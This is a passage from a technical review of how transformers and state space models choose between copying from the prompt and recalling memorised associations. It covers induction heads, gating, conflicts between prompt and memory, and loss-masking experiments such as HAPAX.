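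The formula with f_r and f_v also requires a very large vocabulary, firmly stored partners and an induction head that still has only a modest effect on the logits. The usual partner of the token in the question must also not appear in an unrelated pair. This last condition matters for small vocabularies. According to Musat and colleagues, dropping it adds an error on the order of n(1 − f_r)/C, where n is the number of pairs in the prompt and C the number of common tokens. With four pairs, 16 common tokens and f_r = 0.1, this error is about 0.2, as large as the predicted factor.

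The proof of the repetition result assumes that all tokens are rare and that the prompt contains many more pairs than copies. The bursty sequences in the 2022 experiments had three copies among eight pairs, so the theorem describes them only loosely. Both theorems describe the gradient at a given moment and do not predict which solution the model will have at the end of training.

### When varied tokens produce binding IDs

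Repetitive data allow shortcuts other than storing each word's partner in the weights. In Li and Webb's task, which used prompts like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a model had to read the pairing from the prompt, but it could do this with or without tagging each pair with a binding ID.

To find out whether a model uses such tags, the researchers measured a flip rate:

1. They averaged the vectors at the last position over many prompts that ask about the first name, and did the same for prompts that ask about the second.
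2. In a new prompt about the first name, they subtracted the first average from the vector at the last position and added the second. For prompts about the second name, they did the reverse. The names in these tests were not among those used for the averages.
3. They counted how often the answer changed to the other name's trait.

A high flip rate means the model represents which pair the question is about in a form that carries over to new words. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, any of which could be a name or a trait, the flip rate was 100%. Li and Webb restricted a growing share of the tokens to one role during training, so that some were only names and others only traits. When every token had a fixed role, the flip rate fell to 44%. They tested this effect with the roles reversed, so some of the drop may come from the prompts being unfamiliar.

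The flip rate was also low, at 23%, when the vocabulary had only five tokens, but it was at or near 100% for all larger vocabularies. Five tokens allow at most 800 prompts (20 ordered pairs of names × 20 of traits × 2 questions). A model could memorise the answer to each, though the flip rate does not show whether it did.

Ordinary language resembles the case with fixed roles, since "Alice" is rarely a trait, yet large language models develop binding IDs. A second task suggests that other kinds of variety can make up for fixed roles. The prompt shows three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of another example, and the model has to complete the pattern. A flip means that the model switches to the other pattern. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% for these two patterns and 95% for ten. It also rose from nearly 0% with 200 different training prompts to 100% with 100,000.

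On the binding task, an MLP without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. It received the embeddings of all the tokens at once, joined into one long vector, whereas the MLPs inside a transformer work on one position at a time. This gave it access to both pairs from the start, but it could only take prompts up to a fixed length.

The flip rate shows that a change to the hidden vector can switch the answer from one trait to the other, but not how the MLP finds the answer. The change could swap a binding ID that the name and the trait share, or it could just switch the output from the second token in the prompt to the fourth, without any tag on the trait itself. Li and Webb leave the MLP's mechanism as an open question. There is more evidence for the transformer, where patching identified two first-layer heads that carry information about which pair the question concerns. Their outputs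 depended more on the pair's place in the prompt than on the words.

### Why in-context learning can fade

A model may learn one solution and later replace it with another. When Li and Webb trained a 12-layer transformer on the pattern task with only 50 tokens, it reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer model with less than 1% as many parameters took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

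Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers in which a form of memorising replaced in-context learning. Each prompt showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a new drawing of one of the two characters. The models first learned to match the new drawing to one of the two images and copy its label. Later they switched to the hybrid strategy, in which the weights link a character to its label but the model can only choose among labels in the prompt. The switch was gradual, with both strategies present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

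In-context learning and the hybrid strategy use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it, but they differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first-layer heads attend to the previous token, as in the usual induction circuit. For the hybrid strategy, they attend to the label itself, and the second layer matches the new drawing with the label it had in training. To test this, Singh and colleagues took versions of the model saved during training and replaced their second-layer and output weights with those from the end of training. The replacement made little difference to the behaviour of versions saved from the time in-context learning appeared.

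Because of these shared heads, the strategies both compete and help each other, which the paper calls "coopetition". On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly when given the second-layer and output weights of a model that had already converged on the hybrid strategy. So in-context learning emerged more easily when the data also allowed another solution. But it never appeared if training on other data had already fully established the hybrid strategy.

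The hybrid strategy probably replaces in-context learning eventually because its matching problem is easier. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of a character, while the hybrid strategy matches a drawing with a label that never changes. When Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, in-context learning no longer faded. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer model trained with identical drawings. Variation between drawings can therefore help in-context learning emerge but contribute to its decline later. Two occurrences of the same token always have the same embedding, which may be one reason induction heads persist in language models.

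### How many tasks can a model memorise before it generalises?

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines how large a fixed set of recurring tasks can become before a model stops memorising it. The training texts use an alphabet of ten symbols. Each text is generated from one of K tables, which give the probability of each next symbol after the current one. The model is not told which table generated a text.

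A two-layer transformer can predict such texts in two ways. It can use a kind of induction head to count which symbols have followed the current one so far, which works for any table. Or it can recognise which of the K tables the text comes from and use a copy stored in its weights. The second method needs less text to predict well, but it fails on new tables.

| Number of tables | Earlier in training | Later in training |
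|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | recognises stored tables | recognises stored tables |
| About 94 to 7,000 | counts | recognises stored tables |
| Above about 7,000 | counts | counts |

(Before either stage, the models simply predict each symbol according to how often it has appeared in the text.)

The lower threshold arises because the induction head takes about the same time to form however many tables there are, while memorising takes longer as the number grows. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the two speeds. When they slowed the learning of attention to the previous token, the threshold roughly doubled. When they told the model which table each text came from, so that it could memorise faster, the threshold rose about tenfold. With 94 tables, some of the 64 runs from different random starts formed an induction head early, and the rest had not formed one after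 50,000 steps.

Between the thresholds, the model generalises first because counting is faster to learn. It later switches to the stored tables because they give a lower loss on the training data, and its predictions for new tables get worse. This is overfitting, and stopping training earlier would avoid it.

The upper threshold appears to be a limit on capacity. The closer K came to it, the longer the models kept counting before they switched. Extrapolating from these times gave the figure of 7,000, while an estimate based on how many tables the models memorised gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the network, the main bottleneck was the second MLP, which turns a summary of the text into probabilities for the next symbol. Removing one of its hidden layers lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. These numbers are for ten symbols and a 64-dimensional model, so a larger model could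 have very different thresholds.

Even when the model relies on stored tables, it has to use the prompt to select one. It averages information from the whole text into a vector that identifies the table. When Gibson and colleagues patched this vector from one text into another, the model predicted the second text's symbols with the first text's table. The hybrid strategy with images also uses the prompt to select among associations stored in the weights.

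### Gating in state space models

Data that lead a transformer to use the prompt may not do the same for another architecture. Chan and colleagues found that recurrent networks with as many parameters as their transformers did not learn in context from the same data. Like recurrent networks, newer state space models such as Mamba process text from left to right and keep a fixed-size memory instead of attending back to every token. A gate controls how quickly old content fades from this memory.

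Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Importance of Gating* that strong gating, which makes content fade quickly, can lead such models to memorise first. In their basic task, each of P items has one of two possible labels as its usual label. A prompt lists some items with labels, and the model must then give the label of one of them. The correct answer is always the label in the prompt, which differs from the item's usual label with probability ε.

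Let s be the share of the relevant item's signal that is still in memory when the question comes. For a simplified one-layer model, the researchers compare how fast the two solutions grow at the start of training:

speed of retrieval / speed of memorising = P s² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + s)²)

The speeds are equal when s is about √((1 − 2ε)/P). With 100 items and ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.09, so retrieval grows faster than memorising at first if more than 9% of the signal survives. With 10,000 items, the threshold is below 1%. More items and less reliable labels thus favour retrieval, in line with the experiments on transformers, but how many items or how much label noise it needs depends on how much of the signal the gate preserves. If the memory loses 10% of its content with each token, the signal falls below the 9% threshold for 100 items after about 23 tokens.

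A model that starts by memorising can still learn to retrieve, but the time this takes grows roughly as 1/(s ln(1/s)), where s is measured at the start of training. Lowering s from 1% to 0.1% makes it take nearly seven times as long. Since s shrinks exponentially with distance, the model can take an extremely long time to learn to use information far back in the prompt.

Tong and colleagues saw this delay in models trained to look up pairs in lists of up to 512 pairs. The pairs came from a fixed dictionary, but each of the eight tokens in a value had a 0.1 probability of being changed. A model that had only memorised the dictionary would get a whole value right 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. Models with strong gating stayed near 43% throughout training, while those with weak gating eventually reached perfect accuracy. The weaker the gating, the sooner they reached it.

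Weak gating leads to errors in long prompts because the memory also keeps irrelevant items. According to the theory, a model with 64 dimensions and no fading makes errors 16% of the time with 64 irrelevant items in the prompt and 46% of the time with 6,400, compared with 50% for guessing. Fading removes most of this noise but also limits how far back in the prompt the model can retrieve information. In the experiments with lists, models with stronger gating performed better on prompts longer than those in training, as long as the relevant pairs came near the end.

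The researchers also changed the gating of pretrained Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters before fine-tuning them to call software tools. Each prompt listed the available tools, with the most relevant usually first and therefore furthest from the answer. Models with weaker gating chose and called the right tool somewhat more often, and called unlisted tools less often. Gating made no clear difference to how well the models handled longer lists than they saw in training.

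## What happens when a memorised pair and the prompt disagree?

The prompt "Italy Paris France Rome France" pairs France with the wrong capital, and the model must predict the token after the second "France". An induction head can find the earlier "France" and raise the logit for "Rome", while the weights that store France's real capital raise the logit for "Paris". Both add to the same residual stream, so apart from the rescaling step, each token's logit is the sum of their contributions.

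### Adding the two scores

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, calculated this total for a two-layer transformer. Its attention heads form the usual induction circuit, and its MLP stores how often each token follows each other token in the training data. If the attention weights are strong enough, the score of token v after the final token q is approximately

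score(v) = ln P(v after q) + τ · n(v)/n

Here P is the stored probability, n(v) is the number of times v follows q in the prompt, and n is the number of times any token does. The strength of the induction head is τ. (The formula needs a correction if the prompt begins with q.)

Suppose τ is 5 and the prompt gives "Rome" as the capital of both France and Palau. Palau's real capital is Ngerulmud. The stored probabilities below are invented.

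| Question | Answer | Stored probability | Its logarithm | Added by the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 | **−0.02** |
| France | Rome | 0.001 | −6.91 | 5 | −1.91 |
| Palau | Ngerulmud | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0 | −1.20 |
| Palau | Rome | 0.01 | −4.61 | 5 | **0.39** |

After "France", the model is 6.6 times as likely to answer "Paris" as "Rome". After "Palau", it is 4.9 times as likely to answer "Rome" as "Ngerulmud". The prompt's answer is more likely than the memorised one when τ is greater than the logarithm of the ratio between their stored probabilities. This logarithm is 6.89 for France and 3.40 for Palau. The outcome therefore depends on how likely training has made the false answer as well as the true one.

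The formula uses the false answer's share of the pairs in the prompt, so repeating "Palau Rome" eight times has no more effect than stating it once. Contradictory statements reduce each answer's share. If the prompt says "Palau Rome" once and "Palau Oslo" once, and both cities have a stored probability of 0.01, each scores −4.61 + 2.5 = −2.11. The model then answers "Ngerulmud", although it would have given the false answer if the prompt had contained only one of the two statements.

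Wang and Sato looked for this effect in a trained model with 2 million parameters. They trained it on capitals followed by their countries, then gave it prompts that repeatedly paired one capital with two countries, neither of which it had learned to associate with that capital. The model tended to choose whichever country appeared more often, and it answered from its weights more often when the two were equally frequent. It also did so more often when nearly all the pairs named the same country, which the formula allows for if that country had an especially low stored probability.

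### Copying a pair that training never showed

If v never followed q in training, its stored probability is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. No finite τ could offset that, so the model could never copy the pair. Trained induction heads do copy pairs of random tokens, so Wang and Sato replace zero with a small number ε. If ε is one in a million and the stored answer has a probability of 0.98, v scores higher than the stored answer once τ exceeds 13.8.

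The induction head must be strong enough for copying to override a memorised pair. In a first version of the model, where every stored link has a strength of 1, the head adds less than 1 to any logit. A pair with a stored probability of 0.1 starts at −2.3, so copying rarely succeeds. When the prompt contains two continuations that never appeared in training, both start from the same floor, so the weights give neither an advantage.

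Wang and Sato chose the floor themselves, so their result shows that copying such a pair is possible, but it doesn't show how strong a trained model's induction heads need to be. Some floor is still realistic, because a softmax over finite scores never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

### Factual conflicts in trained language models

In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick tested language models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in training text. This fits the formula if models store common facts more firmly.

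In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 47,299 false statements about capitals. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time. Country frequency had the expected effect in 17 models but made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, so they may have firmly memorised the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries. The researchers also had to estimate frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen3's training text.

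When the prompt contained a false statement, larger models usually gave the memorised answer more often. Some of the smaller models, however, had no memorised answer to give. GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters never named a book's author correctly, even without a false statement in the prompt. Their repeating a false author is therefore not evidence that they favour the prompt over memory. Capitals are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had memorised most of them.

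The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of this:

- Replacing the question with a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of" changed Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.
- In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the rate of answers from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of text lowered it by 28 to 39 points.
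- A coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim made every model follow the prompt more often.

The further training that turns a base model into an assistant had no consistent effect either. It lowered the rate of memorised capitals by 10 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 41 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports much stronger reliance on the prompt. When a single passage contradicted a stored fact and nothing else in the prompt cued that fact, four of five models followed the passage at least 94% of the time. How certain the models were of the fact made little difference. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that six models failed to give the trained answer in over 60% of cases where the passage was unrelated and didn't contradict it, so a stronger competing answer isn't always the reason a model fails to give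 a memorised one.

### A gate that chooses the more reliable source

A model could also learn when to trust each source. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Bryan Chan and colleagues study a simplified model with two predictors and a gate:

prediction = α · (in-weights prediction) + (1 − α) · (in-context prediction)

The in-weights predictor uses only the question. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to items that resemble the question. The gate α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from prompt to prompt.

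This formula mixes probabilities instead of adding logits. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a very low stored probability can block an answer that the prompt supports. With a gate, an answer can remain likely even if only one source supports it. For example, if α is 0.5 and "Rome" has a probability near 1 from the prompt and 0.001 from the weights, the mixture gives it about 0.5.

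The best gate chooses the predictor with the lower expected error. For the in-weights predictor, the error falls as the model sees the same question more often. With C possible labels and N exposures, its loss exceeds the lowest possible by about

(C − 1)/2 · ln N/N

More exposures do not bring the in-context predictor's loss below a certain level, because irrelevant labels in the prompt contaminate its average. The paper's example has ten possible labels and eight labelled items in the prompt. If four of the eight are irrelevant, the in-context loss stays at about 0.13 or more. The in-weights loss, including a little unavoidable noise in the labels, is about 0.22 after 100 exposures and 0.04 after 1,000. The gate should therefore switch from the prompt to the weights somewhere between 100 and 1,000 exposures.

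A model's expected error on new data cannot be observed directly, but each new training example tests it, because the model predicts the answer before learning from it. Chan and colleagues prove that standard gradient methods can use the losses on these predictions to learn a gate that does nearly as well, on average, as the best fixed choice for each prompt. The proof gives the gate a separate setting for every prompt, so it does not establish how the gate will handle a contradiction that was absent from training.

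Experiments with small transformers mostly agreed with the theory. The labels in the prompts were swapped so that they contradicted training. With more training data, the models followed the prompt less, and they stopped following it sooner for common classes than for rare ones. One result, with very noisy images of handwritten characters, did not fit the theory. A transformer stopped following the prompt even though a model trained only to memorise never achieved a lower error than one trained to use the prompt, so expected error can't be the whole explanation in that case.

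### Overwriting the prompt by memorising eight pairs

The fine-tuning experiment with invented home cities tested the same idea in a real language model, Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues trained it on eight questions about where a person lives, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. The model learned all four real pairs and two of the invented ones. The researchers then put a false statement, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg," before each question.

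The table gives log-probabilities after fine-tuning, where 0 means near certainty:

| Person | Memorised city | Memorised city, question only | Memorised city, after false statement | "Kjheergg", after false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrqe | Qtbnaaa | −0.01 | **0.00** | −21.69 |
| Kaitlyn | Kingston | 0.00 | **−0.12** | −2.47 |
| Liz | London | 0.00 | −18.29 | **−0.08** |
| Benjamin | Buenos Aires | 0.00 | −25.91 | **−0.04** |

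The memorised city overrode the prompt for Trrrrqe and Kaitlyn, but not for Liz or Benjamin. Without the false statement, the model was almost certain of all four cities, so its confidence did not predict which memorised answers would override the prompt. One possible reason is that, under the formula for adding scores, the result also depends on how unlikely the weights make the false answer, and the table does not include that probability.

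Fine-tuning affected the model's predictions even where the model followed the prompt. After the false statement about Liz, fine-tuning raised the log-probability of "London" from −24.70 in the original model to −18.29.

The choice of false city mattered too. With "Toronto", the model almost always followed the prompt. When the statement said that a person lived in England, nearly every answer was "London", so the model used the country from the prompt and its memorised knowledge of a city there. The experiment shows that memorising can override a prompt, but it used only eight pairs and one small model, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens.

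### Which heads decide?

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found that some attention heads promoted the memorised answer and others promoted the one in the prompt. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) calls these memory heads and context heads and locates them in the middle and later layers. According to that paper, the conflict arises where the model combines their outputs. Using the logit lens on newer models, Fouilhé and colleagues similarly found that the scores of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

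An attention head can make the true answer more likely without retrieving it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) identified two heads that strongly supported the true answer, though both attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt. They lowered the false answer's score more than any other heads did, and did not raise the true answer's score. Because only differences between scores matter, this helped the true answer just as raising its score would have.

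According to Fouilhé and colleagues, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that memory heads and context heads could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. The effect of changing several heads together also differed from the sum of their individual effects. A label such as "memory head" therefore describes what a head did on one set of prompts, and removing that head may not make the model rely on its memory on other prompts.

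Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed whole activation vectors instead of individual heads:

1. They put a false answer either in a relevant sentence, such as one that places Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas instead of Antarctica, or in an irrelevant one about gardening.
2. They averaged the model's activations over many sentences of each kind and subtracted the relevant average from the irrelevant one.
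3. They added this difference to the activations for new prompts to discourage copying, or subtracted it to encourage copying.

Before the change, the models almost never gave the true answer when a sentence stated a false one with authority. Adding the difference at the position of the false answer raised the rate of true answers to as much as 66% in Gemma2-2B, on one set of questions, but to only 25% in the smaller OLMo-2-1B. When the prompt mentioned the false answer only vaguely, subtracting the difference made Gemma2-2B copy it up to 34% of the time and OLMo-2-1B up to 15%.

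Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying took a tenth of the strength needed to restore recall, and it worked at several positions. Restoring recall worked only at the position of the false answer and made the text less fluent. But in both of these models, restoring recall had the higher peak success rate. The instructions also told the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one, which may have made recall harder to restore.

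### What a conflict can prove

These interventions show that both routes exist in one model. Farahani and colleagues kept only questions for which a model could give either the true answer or the false one, depending on the context. When the model copied the false answer, changing its activations could bring back the true one, so the model had not lost it.

When the prompt contradicts a memorised fact, how often a model follows each source depends on the facts, the wording and how the prompt presents the false claim. For Qwen3-14B, a new phrasing changed the result almost completely, and there is no neutral phrasing that would give a true rate. The rate therefore does not show which source is primary. A model that always copied from the prompt in such a test could still rely on its weights for most questions in ordinary use, when the prompt does not contain an answer.

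### Giving the two kinds of learning separate spaces

In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that memorising and learning from the prompt interfere because a transformer represents the question and the context in the same vectors. They trained transformers to label handwritten characters and compared the final vectors for the character being labelled. In models that memorised well, these vectors formed a separate cluster for each character but hardly changed with the labels in the prompt. In models that used the prompt well, the vectors reflected those labels but separated the characters poorly. This correlation does not prove that the shared representation causes the interference.

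Their alternative, CoQE, has two encoders. One represents each item on its own, without access to the rest of the prompt. The other reads the labelled examples and produces a vector for the task. The output is the dot product of the two:

output = (vector from the context) · (vector for the question)

For classification, the model also stores a vector for every label in its weights. If a label appears in the prompt, the model uses a vector computed from the examples instead of the stored one. It then compares the character with the vectors for all the labels.

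This did not happen without help. In ordinary training, the vectors from the prompt came to resemble the stored ones, and the model stopped using the context. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the scores during training:

| Initial noise level | Accuracy from the prompt | Accuracy from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 100% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% |
| 5 | 91% | 89% |
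| 9 | 86% | 73% |

At the best settings, CoQE did well on both tests, whereas standard transformers tended to do well on one at the expense of the other. But even CoQE lost some memorised answers as it became better at using the prompt. (Chance is 50% on the prompt test.)

The prompt test also leaves out part of the conflict. It gives familiar characters the new labels 0 and 1 and counts only those two as possible answers, so a character's memorised label cannot be the answer, however high its score. High accuracy shows that the model can get the new labels from the prompt, but not that it would score them above the memorised one.

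Chen and colleagues also adapted the idea to GPT-2 by preventing the words of a question from attending to the conditions stated before it. After fine-tuning on simple arithmetic problems, this version was much better than an ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 at using new conditions with letters in place of numbers. The method requires a clear boundary between context and question, and the theory covers only single-value answers.

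## What happens to copying when repeated tokens are left out of the loss?

A loss mask can change how often training rewards copying without changing the text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used one to test whether a model needs strong induction heads before it can learn other tasks from examples in the prompt. They describe the work in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, the first version of *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

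HAPAX drops the prediction of the token at position j if, for some earlier position i,

token(i−1) = token(j−1) and token(i) = token(j)

Training ignores the prediction of a token if that token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair in the same context. Suppose a Java program contains "public static void" twice, each time after a different word. The second time, training ignores the predictions of "static" and "void" but still scores "public".

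### A control with as many masked tokens

Şahin and colleagues mainly compare two models with 1 billion parameters that started from the same random weights. They trained both on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They used the normal loss for one model and HAPAX for the other, which left 31.7% of the predictions out of the loss.

Scoring fewer predictions might by itself slow a model's learning. To control for this, the researchers trained a third model with a random mask, which dropped as many predictions from each text as HAPAX would but chose them at random. They trained it for 5,000 steps, about a quarter of the full run, which is long enough for copying to develop. They tested all three models on repeated random tokens.

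| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal loss | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random mask | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The random mask made almost no difference, so HAPAX weakened copying because of which predictions it dropped rather than how many. HAPAX also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, which is full of repetition. We estimate that the HAPAX model typically gave a token that completes a repeated pair about a thirtieth of the probability that the normal model gave it. This assumes that such tokens account for the whole loss gap of 1.09 and that they make up 31.7% of the test text too.

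The HAPAX model could still do some copying at the end of training. Its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below the normal model's. If the normal model still scored about 94%, the HAPAX model scored roughly 30%, which is higher than its score at step 5,000.

Tokens that are almost the same may be one reason. "National" with a space in front of it and "National" without one are different tokens, so the mask leaves the prediction in the loss when one replaces the other. But their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 would mean they point in exactly the same direction), so a head that copies one also tends to promote the other. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a model with a stricter mask, which treats two tokens as equal if their similarity is above 0.3. This mask dropped 52.5% of the predictions from the loss, and accuracy on repeated random tokens was 89% below normal.

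### Why the mask is not neutral

Şahin and colleagues mostly describe HAPAX as removing the incentive to copy. It also gives the model an incentive not to copy, because the next token determines whether the mask drops a prediction from the loss. Suppose "tall" has followed "Bob" once and "Bob" appears again. The mask drops the prediction if the next word is "tall" and keeps it otherwise. So whenever the prediction after the second "Bob" is scored, "tall" is wrong, and training lowers its probability.

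The paper does not calculate how strong this effect is, but we can work it out from the definition of the mask. Let p be the probability that the old continuation is right again. Give those predictions a weight of w in the loss and all others a weight of 1. The loss is lowest when the model gives the old continuation a probability of

w p / (w p + 1 − p)

In normal training w is 1, and the formula gives p, the true probability. HAPAX sets w to 0, so the best probability is 0 however often the old continuation is right. A random mask drops right and wrong repetitions equally often, so its best answer is still p. Suppose the word after the second "Bob" is "tall" in 60% of texts, "smiled" in 30% and "left" in 10%:

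| Training | "tall" | "smiled" | "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal loss | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Random mask | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| HAPAX | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

To reach the last row, a model has to know which word followed the first "Bob". Heads that find the earlier continuation are therefore still useful under HAPAX, but the model has to lower that token's probability instead of raising it.

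The same applies to common phrases that need no copying. The loss includes the prediction of "the" in the first "of the" in a text but leaves it out in every later one. From then on, "the" is never the correct answer when a prediction after "of" is scored, although it is often the most likely next word in ordinary text. The mask excludes more of these common continuations as the text goes on.

Several of the paper's results fit this account:

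- When the test repeated passages from Wikipedia instead of random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy rose at first, as it learned the language, and then fell as training went on. Şahin and colleagues themselves read this as a growing incentive not to repeat text.
- In two additional pairs of runs, the normal model's loss at the 500th token settled at about 0.42 below its loss at the 50th. With HAPAX the difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so the model predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones. A model that had only failed to learn copying would have no obvious reason to get worse.
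- Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated 100 continuations from each model for fluency. It judged 84% of the normal model's continuations not fluent, and in the published examples that model soon starts repeating itself. The HAPAX model did better.

The negative difference disappears on tokens that do not complete a repeated pair. Both models gradually learned to use a long context on these tokens, and Şahin and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

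A neutral mask could not depend on what the next token is. It might, for example, drop the prediction whenever the current token has appeared earlier in the text. That would remove both the reward for copying correctly and the penalty for copying wrongly, but in a long text it would probably leave few predictions to learn from.

### Heads that find the right token and suppress it

In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. Their scores rose sharply early on and later declined. Only one head in the HAPAX model passed 0.8, and the scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. In two other pairs of runs, started from different random weights, the counts were 8 and 9 with the normal loss and 1 and 2 with HAPAX. These runs are not exact repeats of the main experiment, because they used different hardware and numerical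 precision and stopped at 18,000 steps, but the contrast is large in all three pairs.

To see what the heads did with the token they found, the researchers replaced the output of each model's ten highest-scoring heads with its average, one head at a time. They did this only at the last position, to keep the information from previous-token heads intact. Replacing the output of a head that copies should make the right token less likely. For 6 of the 10 heads in the HAPAX model, it made the right token more likely, so these heads attended to that token but lowered its probability. The normal model had two such heads among its top ten.

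The calculation above may explain why such heads form, but this explanation goes beyond the paper. The count alone is weak evidence for it, because about five of the ten heads would suppress the token if training had left each head's effect to chance. The falling accuracy on repeated Wikipedia text is better evidence that training discouraged copying.

Şahin and colleagues suggest another reason why some matching survived. Previous-token heads have uses besides copying, such as joining the fragments of a word split into several tokens. Once they have recorded at each position which token came before it, a later head may match that information with the current token even if training never rewarded this. The random query and key matrices of a new model may already give some heads a slight tendency to match.

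They tested this by patching between two stages of training:

1. They took the normal model at step 5,000, when layer 4 contained a strong previous-token head but no head up to that layer matched strongly.
2. They saved the output of layer 4 and patched it into the same model as it was before any training.
3. They measured the prefix-matching scores of the later heads, whose weights were still random.

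The highest score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads with the highest scores after patching were also among the top five in the fully trained normal model. The scores of two of the top three heads in the trained HAPAX model, which started from the same random weights, also rose in this test. The starting weights therefore seem to influence which heads end up matching. But 0.122 is far below 0.8, so most of the matching in a normal model comes from training.

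Two attempts to act on the heads directly failed because the models still learned to copy as long as the loss rewarded it. The researchers therefore changed the loss on tokens instead. In one attempt, they added a penalty for the prefix-matching attention pattern. When they measured the pattern on random sequences, the model learned not to use it there but still used it in ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, the scores fell everywhere, but the model learned to get the same information from the position one token further on and could still copy. A low prefix-matching score therefore does not prove that a model cannot copy. In the other attempt, they took a model with 160 million parameters and reset the weights of every head whose score passed 0.3. The model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

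### Weighting repeated tokens instead of dropping them

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small models with the loss on repeated tokens multiplied by a weight w of 0, 1, 2 or 4. The models had 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads and no MLP.

Wang and Murfet did not pick the tokens with a rule about repeated pairs. They measured how strongly each token in the training text affected each head of a model they had already trained:

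1. They let the weights of one head drift at random near their trained values, with the rest of the model frozen, and recorded the overall loss and the loss on a particular token.
2. From these records they calculated the head's susceptibility to the token. This is minus the covariance between the overall loss and the amount by which the token's loss exceeds it, and it estimates how the head would respond if the token counted for slightly more in training.
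3. With 16 heads, each token had 16 susceptibilities. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists differ most. The first direction accounted for about 96% of the variation and the second for only about 2%, but the second separated tokens that completed a repeated sequence, which had strongly negative values, from most others.

They then used the second value to set each token's weight in the loss. Tokens below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment, and tokens above 0 always got a weight of 1. Between −2 and 0 the weight changed linearly, so in the experiment that used a weight of 4, a token at −1 got a weight of 2.5.

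The researchers trained four models with each weighting. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner than normal and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, as you would expect if both kinds of head develop as part of the same circuit.

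These weights also depend on the next token, because a word gets a strongly negative value when it completes a repetition but not when another token appears there. If the formula for w holds at least roughly, the weights change both how soon the model learns to copy and how strongly it should copy. An old continuation that is right 60% of the time should get a probability of 0.75 with a weight of 2 and 0.86 with a weight of 4. Those probabilities are too high for ordinary text, and the probability of 0 that results from a weight of 0 is too low. Wang and Murfet compared one run per weighting, and the model with the normal weight did have the lowest loss on the original text, while the model with a weight of 0 had the highest.

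The intervention was not perfectly targeted, because a weight of 0 also changed how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. HAPAX reduced induction heads in a much larger model with a rule that needs no measurements, but such a rule is no help with structures that are harder to spot in the text. Wang and Murfet did not test whether the small models could learn new tasks from examples.

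### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

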